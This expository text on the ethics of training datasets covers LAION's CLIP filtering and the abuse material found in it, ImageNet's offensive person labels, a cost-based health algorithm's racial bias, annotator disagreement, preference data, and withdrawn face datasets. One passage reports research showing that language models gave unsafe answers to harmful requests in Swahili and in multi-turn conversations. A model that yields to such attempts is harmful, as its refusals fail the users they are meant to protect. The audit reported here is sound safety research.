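The LAION datasets came before CommonPool, and their creators used a different automatic filter. LAION wanted an open equivalent of the private data used to train CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. To build LAION-400M, released in 2021, LAION ran CLIP on image-caption pairs from Common Crawl and kept the roughly 414 million that scored at least 0.3.

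Birhane and colleagues tried the search page that LAION had put online with the dataset. Harmless words such as "Desi", "nun", "Latina" and "aunty" brought up pornography, and some of the results showed rape. The search software might have partly caused these results, so they also counted captions. Of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28% (10,658) had a sexual term in the caption or the web address, and LAION's own safety label marked only 918 of these as unsafe.

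That count is less reliable than it looks, because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel". The search results are better evidence because the researchers could see that the pictures came from pornographic sites.

Birhane and colleagues also tested CLIP as a filter. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, the caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, and a caption calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's cut-off falls between these scores, so its filter would keep the insulting caption and discard the accurate one. Birhane and colleagues wrote the captions to provoke a failure, so the example does not show how often this happens in real data. Still, LAION had reason to check the filter, because OpenAI had already published evidence of bias in CLIP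 and had advised against untested uses in the model's documentation.

The paper asked how many images of sexual abuse would be acceptable in a dataset of a billion, given that no filter is perfect. LAION then released the much larger LAION-5B in 2022. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. The report found more than 3,000 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), and outside checks confirmed 1,008.

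Most American institutions may not legally view such images, even to study them. Researchers therefore use software that computes a digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images, as the AI Incident Database explains. Thiel's team reported its matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a Canadian child protection organisation confirmed them where it could. The method finds only images already identified as abuse, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that the researchers examined only a small portion of the material. The true number is therefore likely higher.

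Even so, 3,000 images among 5.8 billion is about one in two million. Inspecting a few thousand random images would probably not find even one, but a fingerprint check can. IT World Canada reports that Thiel recommended such checks for every future scraped dataset. LAION had to process each image to score its caption, so it could have added a fingerprint check at that point, with help from a child protection organisation.

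LAION took its datasets down, telling Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content". In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the material that had been detected. This protects people who download the new version, but LAION cannot recall copies of the old table or pictures that users had already downloaded, because it never hosted the images. Some of those users had trained commercial products. Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion trained on LAION data, told Bloomberg that it had filtered the data first.

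Birhane and colleagues had argued in 2021 against withdrawing LAION-400M, preferring a licence that restricted it to research. Big companies keep their scraped datasets private, and these probably have the same faults, but nobody outside can check. Researchers can examine an open dataset, and Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was open. But the argument for openness is much weaker for illegal images of children, since every download makes another copy and no researcher needs the public to have them.

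### Does scale drown out bad data?

Several creators told Orr and Crawford that low-quality data matters less as a dataset grows, and some thought the same of socially harmful content. Birhane and colleagues trace this belief, "scale beats noise", to work on ALIGN, a Google model trained on more than a billion uncleaned image-text pairs. The reasoning is that captions are wrong in different ways, so the errors average out.

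This holds for random mistakes. Suppose a model estimates what a word refers to from n examples. In a simplified case, its expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n

where σ² measures the random scatter among the examples and b is any slant that they share. If σ² is 1 and b is 0.1, the error is 0.02 with a hundred examples and 0.010001 with a million. More data removes the scatter but leaves the slant. A picture of a dog with the caption "IMG_2041" is scatter. Thousands of pornographic pictures with "Latina" in the caption are slant, and scraping ten times as much of the same web makes the model more confident in the association.

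Gadre and colleagues tested how dataset size affects accuracy. They trained models on subsets of CommonPool, using the same amount of computing for each, so a model with a smaller dataset went over it more times. More data was always better when they chose the subsets at random, but a model trained on a much smaller, filtered subset was more accurate than one trained on the whole pool.

| Part of CommonPool | Pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average over 38 tests |
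|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's filtering method | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| The 30% with the best CLIP scores | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Best CLIP scores, and similar to ImageNet's pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

So bad data lowers accuracy even among billions of examples, and creators who refuse to filter because they expect a dataset's size to make up for bad data are wrong even if they care only about accuracy. The results do not show that filtering makes models less harmful. The best filters used CLIP's scores, the same scores that ranked the housewife description above the astronaut one, and Gadre and colleagues found demographic biases in how their models classified faces.

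The idea of dilution makes little sense for privacy. A passport scan is just as exposed among 12.8 billion other items, and a pool twice the size will contain about twice as many passport scans. Researchers have also got image generators to reproduce particular training pictures almost exactly, so a model can retain individual pictures. Including abuse images likewise wrongs the victims, whatever share of the dataset the images make up.

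Size also makes bad data harder to find. "At some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit," the C4 creator told Orr and Crawford. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024), in *SoUnD Framework*, add that scraped data lacks the labels that normally tell an auditor where to look. They propose starting with who appears in the data and what kind of content it contains, then checking which groups appear alongside which content. Birhane and colleagues made this last kind of check when they searched for "nun". Even if a dataset is too large to read in full, a team can check a sample before release. Hong and colleagues, working from outside, checked a thousandth of the pool.

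### Opt-outs and robots.txt as consent

Creators of scraped datasets seldom ask permission, but they often point out that people can refuse. Website owners can refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should leave alone. According to Hong and colleagues, the file is a request and has no legal force in itself. Some AI companies have faced accusations that their crawlers ignore it.

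Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but many sites refused crawling only after the last snapshot used for CommonPool. The script that downloads the images does not check robots.txt again. It obeys only a tag on each image, so an owner who has already refused crawling for the whole site must also tag every image. Even then, the script downloads the image before it reads the tag, and the site owner pays for the traffic.

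Some site owners block the download script. In the audit, 21.4% of the links failed, although every image had been available when the curators built the pool. Sites refused access in 19% of those failures, or about 4% of all links. Dead pages and technical faults caused most of the other failures. Anyone who downloaded the pool earlier may still have the images from sites that now refuse access.

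A script that checked the current robots.txt before each download would respect many more of these refusals. The developers say this is impractical, and checking millions of sites would slow downloads. The dataset's makers and users could bear that burden, which now falls on site owners.

A site's robots.txt file records what its operator wants, so even a crawler that always obeyed it would not have the consent of the people who appear on the site. A nurse whose portrait is on a hospital's website has no say in that file, and the operator may welcome crawlers because they bring readers.

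Opt-out tools are meant for people like the nurse. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, works with a Spawning AI service that lets people search a dataset for their own material and ask for its removal. LAION offered its search page partly for this purpose, but the page is no longer online. These tools help people who already suspect that their picture is in a dataset, and removing it from the table keeps it out of future downloads. But nobody tells the nurse to look. If she does, she must find every copy of her picture, and she cannot reach people who have already downloaded it. Strangers can also use a search page to look for her.

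A creator who offers an opt-out and acts on it does better than one who does not. But an opt-out only lets people object after their data has been collected, and silence from people who have never heard of a dataset is no evidence that they agree to be in it. Creators who want to rely on consent have to ask first, as FHIBE's did, but this costs too much for a dataset anywhere near the size of CommonPool. Creators who scrape without consent need another justification, and an estimate of how many private documents and unblurred faces their filters will miss.

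## Categories and labels

Filters determine which items stay in a dataset. Many datasets also need a label for each item, and training treats every label as correct, whether it is a measurement or an insult. If a photograph of a man is labelled "loser", training adjusts the model until it labels similar photographs "loser" too.

Labeling data involves several choices. Someone defines the categories, such as "offensive" and "inoffensive". If what matters is hard to observe, someone chooses a substitute to record, such as a hospital's spending on a patient instead of how ill the patient is. Someone then applies the labels, usually following another person's instructions. The finished dataset contains the labels but rarely the reasoning behind them.

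### ImageNet's categories of people

The creators of ImageNet wanted pictures for the nouns of the English language. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms together and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "coffee table" under "table". The full ImageNet had about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them categories of people.

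WordNet has good reason to list insults, since people use them, but ImageNet's creators used the same list to label photographs of real people. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019) reports that a smiling woman in a bikini was labeled "slattern", a young man drinking beer "alcoholic", and a child in sunglasses "failure, loser". Other labels were polite but described things a photograph can't show. For example, ImageNet had a category for debtors and separate categories for assistant and associate professors. Crawford and Paglen compare this labeling to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading people's character from their faces.

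To show what a model would learn from these labels, they launched ImageNet Roulette, a website with a model trained only on the person categories. Visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves and saw how the model classified them. Critics accused the pair of contradicting themselves about consent, because the exhibitions accompanying the essay also used people's faces.

ImageNet's own team was already examining the categories. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had twelve graduate students flag every person category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or "sensitive", meaning it could offend when misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. According to The Art Newspaper, 438 categories were offensive in any context and 1,155 were sensitive. Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word called up a mental image, and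 the team set the cut-off at 4.

| Person categories in the full ImageNet | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Inoffensive, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Inoffensive and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Yang and colleagues also worked out how pictures got into categories that no photograph can show, such as "philanthropist". ImageNet's creators had collected search results for each word and paid online workers to click on the pictures that matched it. Search engines favour the most distinctive pictures, so a search for "Bahamian" mostly returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The workers approved these pictures, partly because people tend to say yes when asked whether something is in a picture. The workers also had no way to object that nationality isn't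 visible.

A model can score well on a meaningless category. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It correctly classified 89% of the test pictures for "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed ancient objects, some with no person in them, so they were easy to tell apart from pictures of cashiers and skiers.

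It is harder to say how much harm the person labels did through models. Most developers used a smaller version of ImageNet made for an annual contest, and only three of its 1,000 categories were of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. ImageNet Roulette showed how the labels could affect a model, but Crawford and Paglen had to build that model themselves. The labels insulted the people in the photographs even without a model, because anyone could browse the labelled pictures for about ten years.

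The ImageNet team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. In March 2021 it announced that it had removed 2,702 of the person categories, leaving 130 (ImageNet, 2021). Paullada and colleagues describe the removal as a response to Crawford and Paglen's essay, but Yang and colleagues date their project to September 2018, a year before the essay appeared.

Crawford and Paglen think deleting words doesn't solve the problem, because no set of categories for people is neutral. Yang and colleagues partly agree. By a "safe" category they mean only one whose name doesn't offend, and they warn that guessing from a photograph that someone belongs to it may still be wrong. They suggest that a system might reasonably identify swimmers to protect them. On this view, whether a category is acceptable depends on its purpose, and a list meant to cover every noun has no particular purpose to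 judge it by.

### Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, found a worse form of the same problem in 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that researchers now at MIT and New York University introduced in 2006. Its creators also started from WordNet's nouns. A program searched the web for each noun, saved the images it found and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The search word became the label, and no annotator checked it. In the original report, *Tiny images*, the creators called the pictures "loosely labeled".

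The categories in 80 Million Tiny Images included racist and misogynistic slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with one racial slur, and other labels included "child molester" and "rape suspect". The dataset also contained photographs taken up women's skirts. Nobody had audited it before, according to Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), although other researchers had cited it more than 1,700 times.

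The creators withdrew the dataset in June 2020, apologised, and asked people to delete their copies. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) quotes their explanation that the dataset was too large, and the images too small, for people to check by eye. This reasonably explains why they missed the offensive pictures, but not why they missed the offensive category names, since a computer can search tens of thousands of words for known slurs in less than a second. ImageNet's creators had made a simple check like this in 2009, when they dropped every category whose WordNet definition included a warning such as "derogatory". Their check missed a lot, but it shows that the idea was available.

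Prabhu and Birhane call this inheritance of faults the "WordNet effect". In an image dataset from the Chinese company Tencent, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had flagged, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy". Withdrawing Tiny Images did not remove those categories from Tencent's dataset or delete the copies of Tiny Images that people had already downloaded.

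### Cost in place of need

Inoffensive, carefully recorded labels can still lead to a flawed model if they measure the wrong thing. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention, such as dedicated nurses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

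Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had the tool's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict, which outsiders rarely get, along with the patients' medical records. The sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The tool used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those between the 55th and the 96th.

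The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the money spent on Black patients also went more often to things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

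Suppose care costs $2,000 per illness for patients in one group and $1,500 in another, because the second group sees doctors less often. A patient with three illnesses in the first group and a patient with four in the second then both cost $6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, so the second patient has to be sicker to get the same help. More data won't remove the gap, because the model already predicts cost perfectly.

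Obermeyer and colleagues first measured the consequences by simulating a fair cut-off. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the disparity, but a hospital could not simply adopt the method, because it uses race to choose patients.

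Next they trained three models in the same way on the same records, again without race, changing only the label each model predicted.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Nothing else differed, so the choice of label must have caused the share to nearly double. Few studies of datasets isolate the effect of one creator's decision this clearly.

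The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) repeats the original study's caveat that its findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's check largely addresses this caveat for that algorithm, but other companies' tools could be better or worse.

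Cost is a tempting label because insurers already record it for everybody, whereas illness is harder to count. But checking the choice need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared the same three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and identified which one produced the least bias.

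Adding more information about each patient or defendant is a less reliable remedy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that it can make predictions of the real outcome worse when the label is a stand-in for that outcome. For example, a court might want to know who will commit a crime but have records only of arrests. A defendant's neighbourhood helps to predict arrest, because police patrol some areas more heavily, but it may reveal little about whether the defendant will commit a crime. Including it can therefore make a model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime.

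### Dialect and hate-speech labels

Some labels, such as the cost of a patient's care, come from records, while others are people's opinions. For example, researchers train abuse-detection software on posts that paid annotators have rated, and the ratings depend on how the annotators interpret the posts.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labeled toxic or offensive in several widely used hate speech datasets. Some words that are friendly in the dialect seem rude to outsiders. Models trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American.

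When the researchers then told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so the original labels partly reflected the absence of this information from the instructions. Some annotators may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment can't show which ratings were right.

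This bias adds to the effect of C4's bad-word filter, which removed pages in the same dialect far more often than pages in white-aligned English. Speakers of the dialect can have their writing left out of the text used to train language models and flagged more often by moderation software.

### What a majority vote removes

Creators often collect several ratings of each item and keep the majority's answer. This works well when there is a right answer and annotators occasionally make mistakes, as with pictures of dogs and cats. When people disagree about what counts as offensive, taking the majority's answer discards the minority's view.

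Suppose that 30% of annotators would find a certain comment offensive, and that a creator picks three annotators at random. The chance that at least two of them call it offensive is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If 30% of people would find a comment offensive, the chance that a majority of randomly chosen annotators will label it offensive is 16% with five annotators and below 2% with 25. Hiring more annotators therefore makes it nearly certain that the comment will get the label "inoffensive", the same label as a comment that nobody minded, even though hiring more looks like better quality control. If the 30% are members of the group that the comment mocks, the majority has overruled the people who understood it best.

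A creator can avoid this by keeping the individual ratings and training the model to predict that 30% of people would object. A dataset with only one person's label for each example cannot show disagreement, and Biderman and Scheirer complain that nearly all datasets in common use are of this kind. They recommend recording how uncertain each label is.

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa:

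κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two annotators each call 80% of posts harmless, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

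A low kappa may mean that the annotators were careless or that the categories don't fit. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, report a kappa of 0.13 for Kenyan posts in a hate-speech dataset whose creators had recruited local fact-checkers as annotators. The annotators had to sort posts into "derogatory", "exclusionary" and "dangerous", a scheme designed for comparing several countries. Kappa was 0.75 for Hausa tweets in a dataset by African researchers, who used categories designed for African languages. Onuoha and colleagues blame the imported categories for the low agreement. That is plausible because the annotators knew the local context, although grading the severity of speech is also a harder task.

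### Annotators who cannot question their instructions

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* that annotation is interpretation, but that annotators have little control over it. In several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that annotate images, they found that clients decide on the categories, managers pass them down, and both treat them as technical facts that are not open to discussion. Other studies of biased labels have often looked for the cause in the annotators' own prejudices.

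For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. The instructions presented the client's view of the world as normal, and workers followed them because they depended on the income and had little security. The software and the performance targets also limited what workers could express. For example, an annotator who thinks that neither "male" nor "female" suits a photograph has to pick one if the software offers only those two labels.

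These studies show how instructions keep annotators from objecting, but they don't measure how many labels are wrong as a result. They fit with the dialect experiment, in which annotators given different information gave different ratings, and they suggest that hiring less prejudiced annotators will not be enough. Crawford and Paglen report that ImageNet's workers sorted an average of 50 images a minute, or about a second each. Someone working at that pace for little pay is also unlikely to write to the creators about a bad category, even if there is an address to write to.

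Protecting annotators can make it harder to check their labels. Disturbing material can harm the people who label it, so a considerate creator may want as few people as possible to see each item. Onuoha and colleagues found that this had led at least one team not to measure agreement, which requires several people to rate the same abusive post. The problem is worst for languages with the fewest annotators, because each person would have to see more. Creators can spread the work over more people, pay for support, and ask for second ratings on only a sample. How much responsibility annotators bear is a separate question, but those in Miceli's studies had little chance to exercise any.

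### The people who rate language models' answers

Developers usually fine-tune a language model using human or automated judgements. Annotators write example answers to sample requests, and they also choose the better of two answers. Developers call these choices preference data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human judgments to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, it had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases.

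A program then learns to give each answer a score, r, that matches the choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, their scores differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. If 95% prefer A, the scores differ by about 2.9, so the gap reflects how divided the raters were. But developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which pushes it towards A in both cases. The 30% who preferred B lose out much as they would in a majority vote, and the result reaches everyone who uses the model.

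*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of a well-known public dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies. The AI company Anthropic built the dataset by asking online workers to chat with a model and choose between two replies. In some chats, the workers picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so that a model could learn to avoid it. The researchers read through the data, trained models on it, and reviewed the 100 most influential papers that cited it. They found poor-quality examples and a weak definition of harm. Models trained on the data behaved differently on safety questions depending on which demographic group was involved. This is better evidence of downstream harm than a list of bad labels would be, because the researchers tested models trained on the data.

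The collection dates from 2022, though, and companies rarely publish the preference data behind their current products, so outsiders can't repeat the audit on the models most people use. Companies also now have AI models do much of the rating, following written principles. This is cheaper and spares people from reading disturbing material, but the judgements then come from whoever writes the principles and from the data that trained the rating model. An old bias in that data can pass into new labels without any annotator seeing it.

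### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

In August 2026, Onuoha and colleagues published the most detailed recent audit of safety data, covering public datasets that developers use to train or test models on harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm and attempts to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. They looked at data in Hausa, which has little, Swahili, which has somewhat more, and French, which has a lot. Many such datasets are advertised as covering a dozen or more languages, so the researchers assessed each language within a dataset separately, using 31 questions about who wrote the examples, who checked them and whether anyone could download them. This gave 25 language portions from 20 datasets.

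Only six of the 25 datasets came with a figure for agreement between annotators in the relevant language. Some descriptions suggested that native speakers had written material that was in fact machine-translated from English. One paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the download contained 300. The same pool of Swahili tweets appeared in four datasets under different category schemes, so a developer who used all four would have much less independent evidence than it seemed.

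The researchers found no original examples of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, and no translated examples of self-harm in Hausa. People often discuss these subjects indirectly, in idioms that a translation from English will not contain. The overall scarcity of data in a language doesn't explain every gap, since Swahili had original data on misinformation, from researchers who studied a Kenyan election, while French had none.

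One dataset's creators translated the same English source material into Hausa and Swahili in the same way, and had one native speaker of each language check 20 samples. They had set a minimum translation quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the creators released both. They had measured the fault before release and could have repaired the Hausa documents or left them out.

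Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to weak safeguards. Researchers had found that a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. A 2026 study found that companies had largely fixed this problem for single requests, but that models still gave harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time in conversations over several turns, depending on the model and the language. Data for testing such conversations in Hausa and Swahili is almost entirely synthetic and machine-translated.

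These findings suggest but do not prove that missing data causes the unsafe answers. One person graded each language portion, and the audit covered only public datasets. Companies train their models largely on private ones, which may include good Hausa safety data that nobody outside has seen. To establish the cause, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such data, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared models that differed only in which of three labels they were trained on.

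## Reuse, licences and withdrawn datasets

After a dataset is released, other people copy it, add labels, merge it with other data and train models on it. New datasets and models built from it are called derivatives, and they can circulate for years after its creators have changed their minds. Creators can try to limit this by attaching a licence, which sets out what users may do, or by retracting the dataset, which means withdrawing it, but both methods have worked badly.

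### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

On one day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed about 2,000 people, most of them students, walking across campus between classes. In 2016 the team released the footage as DukeMTMC, a benchmark for software that tracks people across cameras. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Posters warned passers-by, and nobody asked to be left out, but it is unclear how many people read them.

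Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M the same year, with about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, scraped from the web without their consent. Murgia (2019) reported in *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* that, despite the dataset's name, the people in it included journalists and a technology writer who protested, "I am in no sense a public person".

The Berlin researcher Adam Harvey traced who was using both datasets through the papers that cited them. The users included SenseTime and Megvii, Chinese companies that supply equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the authorities have interned Uyghurs and other Muslims. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) also lists two Chinese military academies and the US Department of Homeland Security as users of DukeMTMC. The citing papers show that these organisations supported or carried out research with the footage,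 but they don't show that the footage led to a working surveillance system harming anyone.

Carlo Tomasi, one of DukeMTMC's creators, apologised and wrote that the team had wanted to study how objects move in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". But the original paper had listed security and surveillance among the possible applications, so surveillance companies were using the data much as its creators had foreseen. Other researchers cropped images of pedestrians from the footage to make DukeMTMC-ReID, a benchmark for recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. Some of the students in the footage later appeared in QMUL-SurvFace, a face recognition dataset partly funded by a company that sells to the police.

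Both datasets were withdrawn after an April 2019 Financial Times report on their use. Duke says it closed the website on 25 April, while Harvey's page lists the withdrawal under May. Murgia reported Microsoft's deletion in June, but wrote that the company had acted within days of the April report.

### The study of 946 papers

In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied how researchers used DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 face benchmark that its creators never withdrew, after their release. They collected papers that cited each dataset or one of its better-known derivatives, sampled each collection, and recorded which data each sampled paper had used. The samples contained 946 different papers and covered a fifth of the collections for DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, and 400 of 7,732 papers for LFW.

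The researchers identified 41 derivatives, 21 of which enabled a new application that could raise new ethical concerns. One of these added masks to the faces in LFW so that software could learn to recognise people with covered faces. Seven derivatives added labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Others only cleaned or cropped the pictures, though cleaning can change the balance between groups if it discards more pictures of some groups than others.

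Derivative datasets take little work to make. The makers of DukeMTMC-ReID could apparently use software to crop the pedestrians from the footage, because the original team had already marked where they were. Otherwise, they would have had to film a crowd and label the footage themselves.

The researchers then counted how often the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the retractions, used each withdrawn dataset.

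| Withdrawn dataset | Uses in sampled 2020 papers | Original data | Derivative datasets | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 73 | 1 | 72 | 0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 54 | 11 | 17 | 26 |

The samples were a fifth of the papers collected, so the totals would be around 365 and 270. Sixty-three of the 73 DukeMTMC uses were of DukeMTMC-ReID, which stayed online, so deleting the original had little effect on most users. Some of the 2020 papers may report work that began before the retractions, and the counts do not distinguish these from papers whose authors ignored the withdrawal. Copies also spread after datasets were withdrawn. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft deleted it.

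Neither retraction told people to stop using the data. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's website stopped working, while the apology ran in the student newspaper. A researcher who found a dead link had no reason to suspect an ethical problem. Peng and colleagues found people on Reddit asking where else they could get the two datasets, though two of those posts mentioned the privacy investigations.

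Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face recognition benchmark, became riskier as the technology improved, though its pictures stayed the same. In 2007, face recognition did so badly on it that few people would have based a product on the results. Companies later began to quote their LFW scores in advertising. Researchers found four that did so, one of which claimed 99.88% accuracy. In 2019 the creators added a notice that nobody should use LFW to judge whether an algorithm is fit for commercial use, partly because it included few people from many groups. The notice has no legal force, because they had released LFW without a licence.

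### Why licences fail

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from distributing derivatives. Peng and colleagues nevertheless found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, while nine had licences that permit commercial use and nine had no licence. Derivative datasets kept the restriction much more often than models did. All four that the researchers checked for DukeMTMC kept its non-commercial terms, as did four of the seven for MS-Celeb-1M.

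A trained model normally doesn't store its training pictures as files, so many developers treat it as a new work with its own licence. Peng and colleagues found 14 online posts asking whether companies could use models trained on non-commercial data. One reply said that nearly everyone assumed they could, because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient". A representative of Keras, a popular machine learning library, wrote that a model does not generally inherit its dataset's licence. A representative of PyTorch, a rival library, thought commercial use might be acceptable but could not give an official answer.

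A company would fairly clearly breach the licence if it trained a model directly on data licensed only for non-commercial use, but it can download a model that a research group trained on the same data. Peng and colleagues call their evidence for this practice "tentative and anecdotal". It shows what some developers believe, but not how many products depend on such models.

A ban on commercial use is also poorly suited to preventing harm. Armies, police forces and other government bodies are not businesses, so a non-commercial licence such as DukeMTMC's may allow them to use the data. Some of the users who most alarmed DukeMTMC's critics were military academies.

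CommonPool's licence covers the table of links and captions but not the pictures, so it gives no permission to use the pictures themselves. It also allows commercial use. The curators wrote that they had made the dataset for academic research and did not condone its use in deployed models, but users can ignore this advice without breaching the licence. Hong and colleagues found people on the project's discussion page who mentioned downloading CommonPool for a company, though perhaps only for research. LAION-5B's creators had also warned against deployment without careful checks for bias, and the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen trained on subsets of the dataset.

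Dataset creators can also use links as an excuse. The creators of HRT Transgender, a face dataset, used YouTube videos without their makers' consent. After a journalist wrote about the dataset, the lead researcher said it had contained only links to the videos.

### Data laundering

Data laundering means passing data through other datasets or models until its origin or restrictions are no longer visible. This can happen unintentionally, and the last person in the chain may believe the data is free to use because it is labelled that way.

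Books3's creators packaged 196,640 books from a pirate library without the rights holders' agreement, and the dataset circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Companies including Meta and Bloomberg trained models on it and released them under their own terms. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Books3 as an example of "license laundering", in which a licence changes or appears where there was none as data is passed on.

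The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, checked such labels by hand for 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models, tracing each dataset back to its creator to find the licence the creator had chosen (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The team had to separate licences for the data from licences for accompanying code, which users easily confuse. More than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on the sites that host them. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% allowed a different kind of use from the creator's own licence, often a broader one.

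The team's search cut the share of datasets with no known licence from 72% to 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had not been passed on with the data. The team published its results in a free online tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, which lets developers filter datasets by their terms. The tool helps only those developers who check the terms and want to comply with them.

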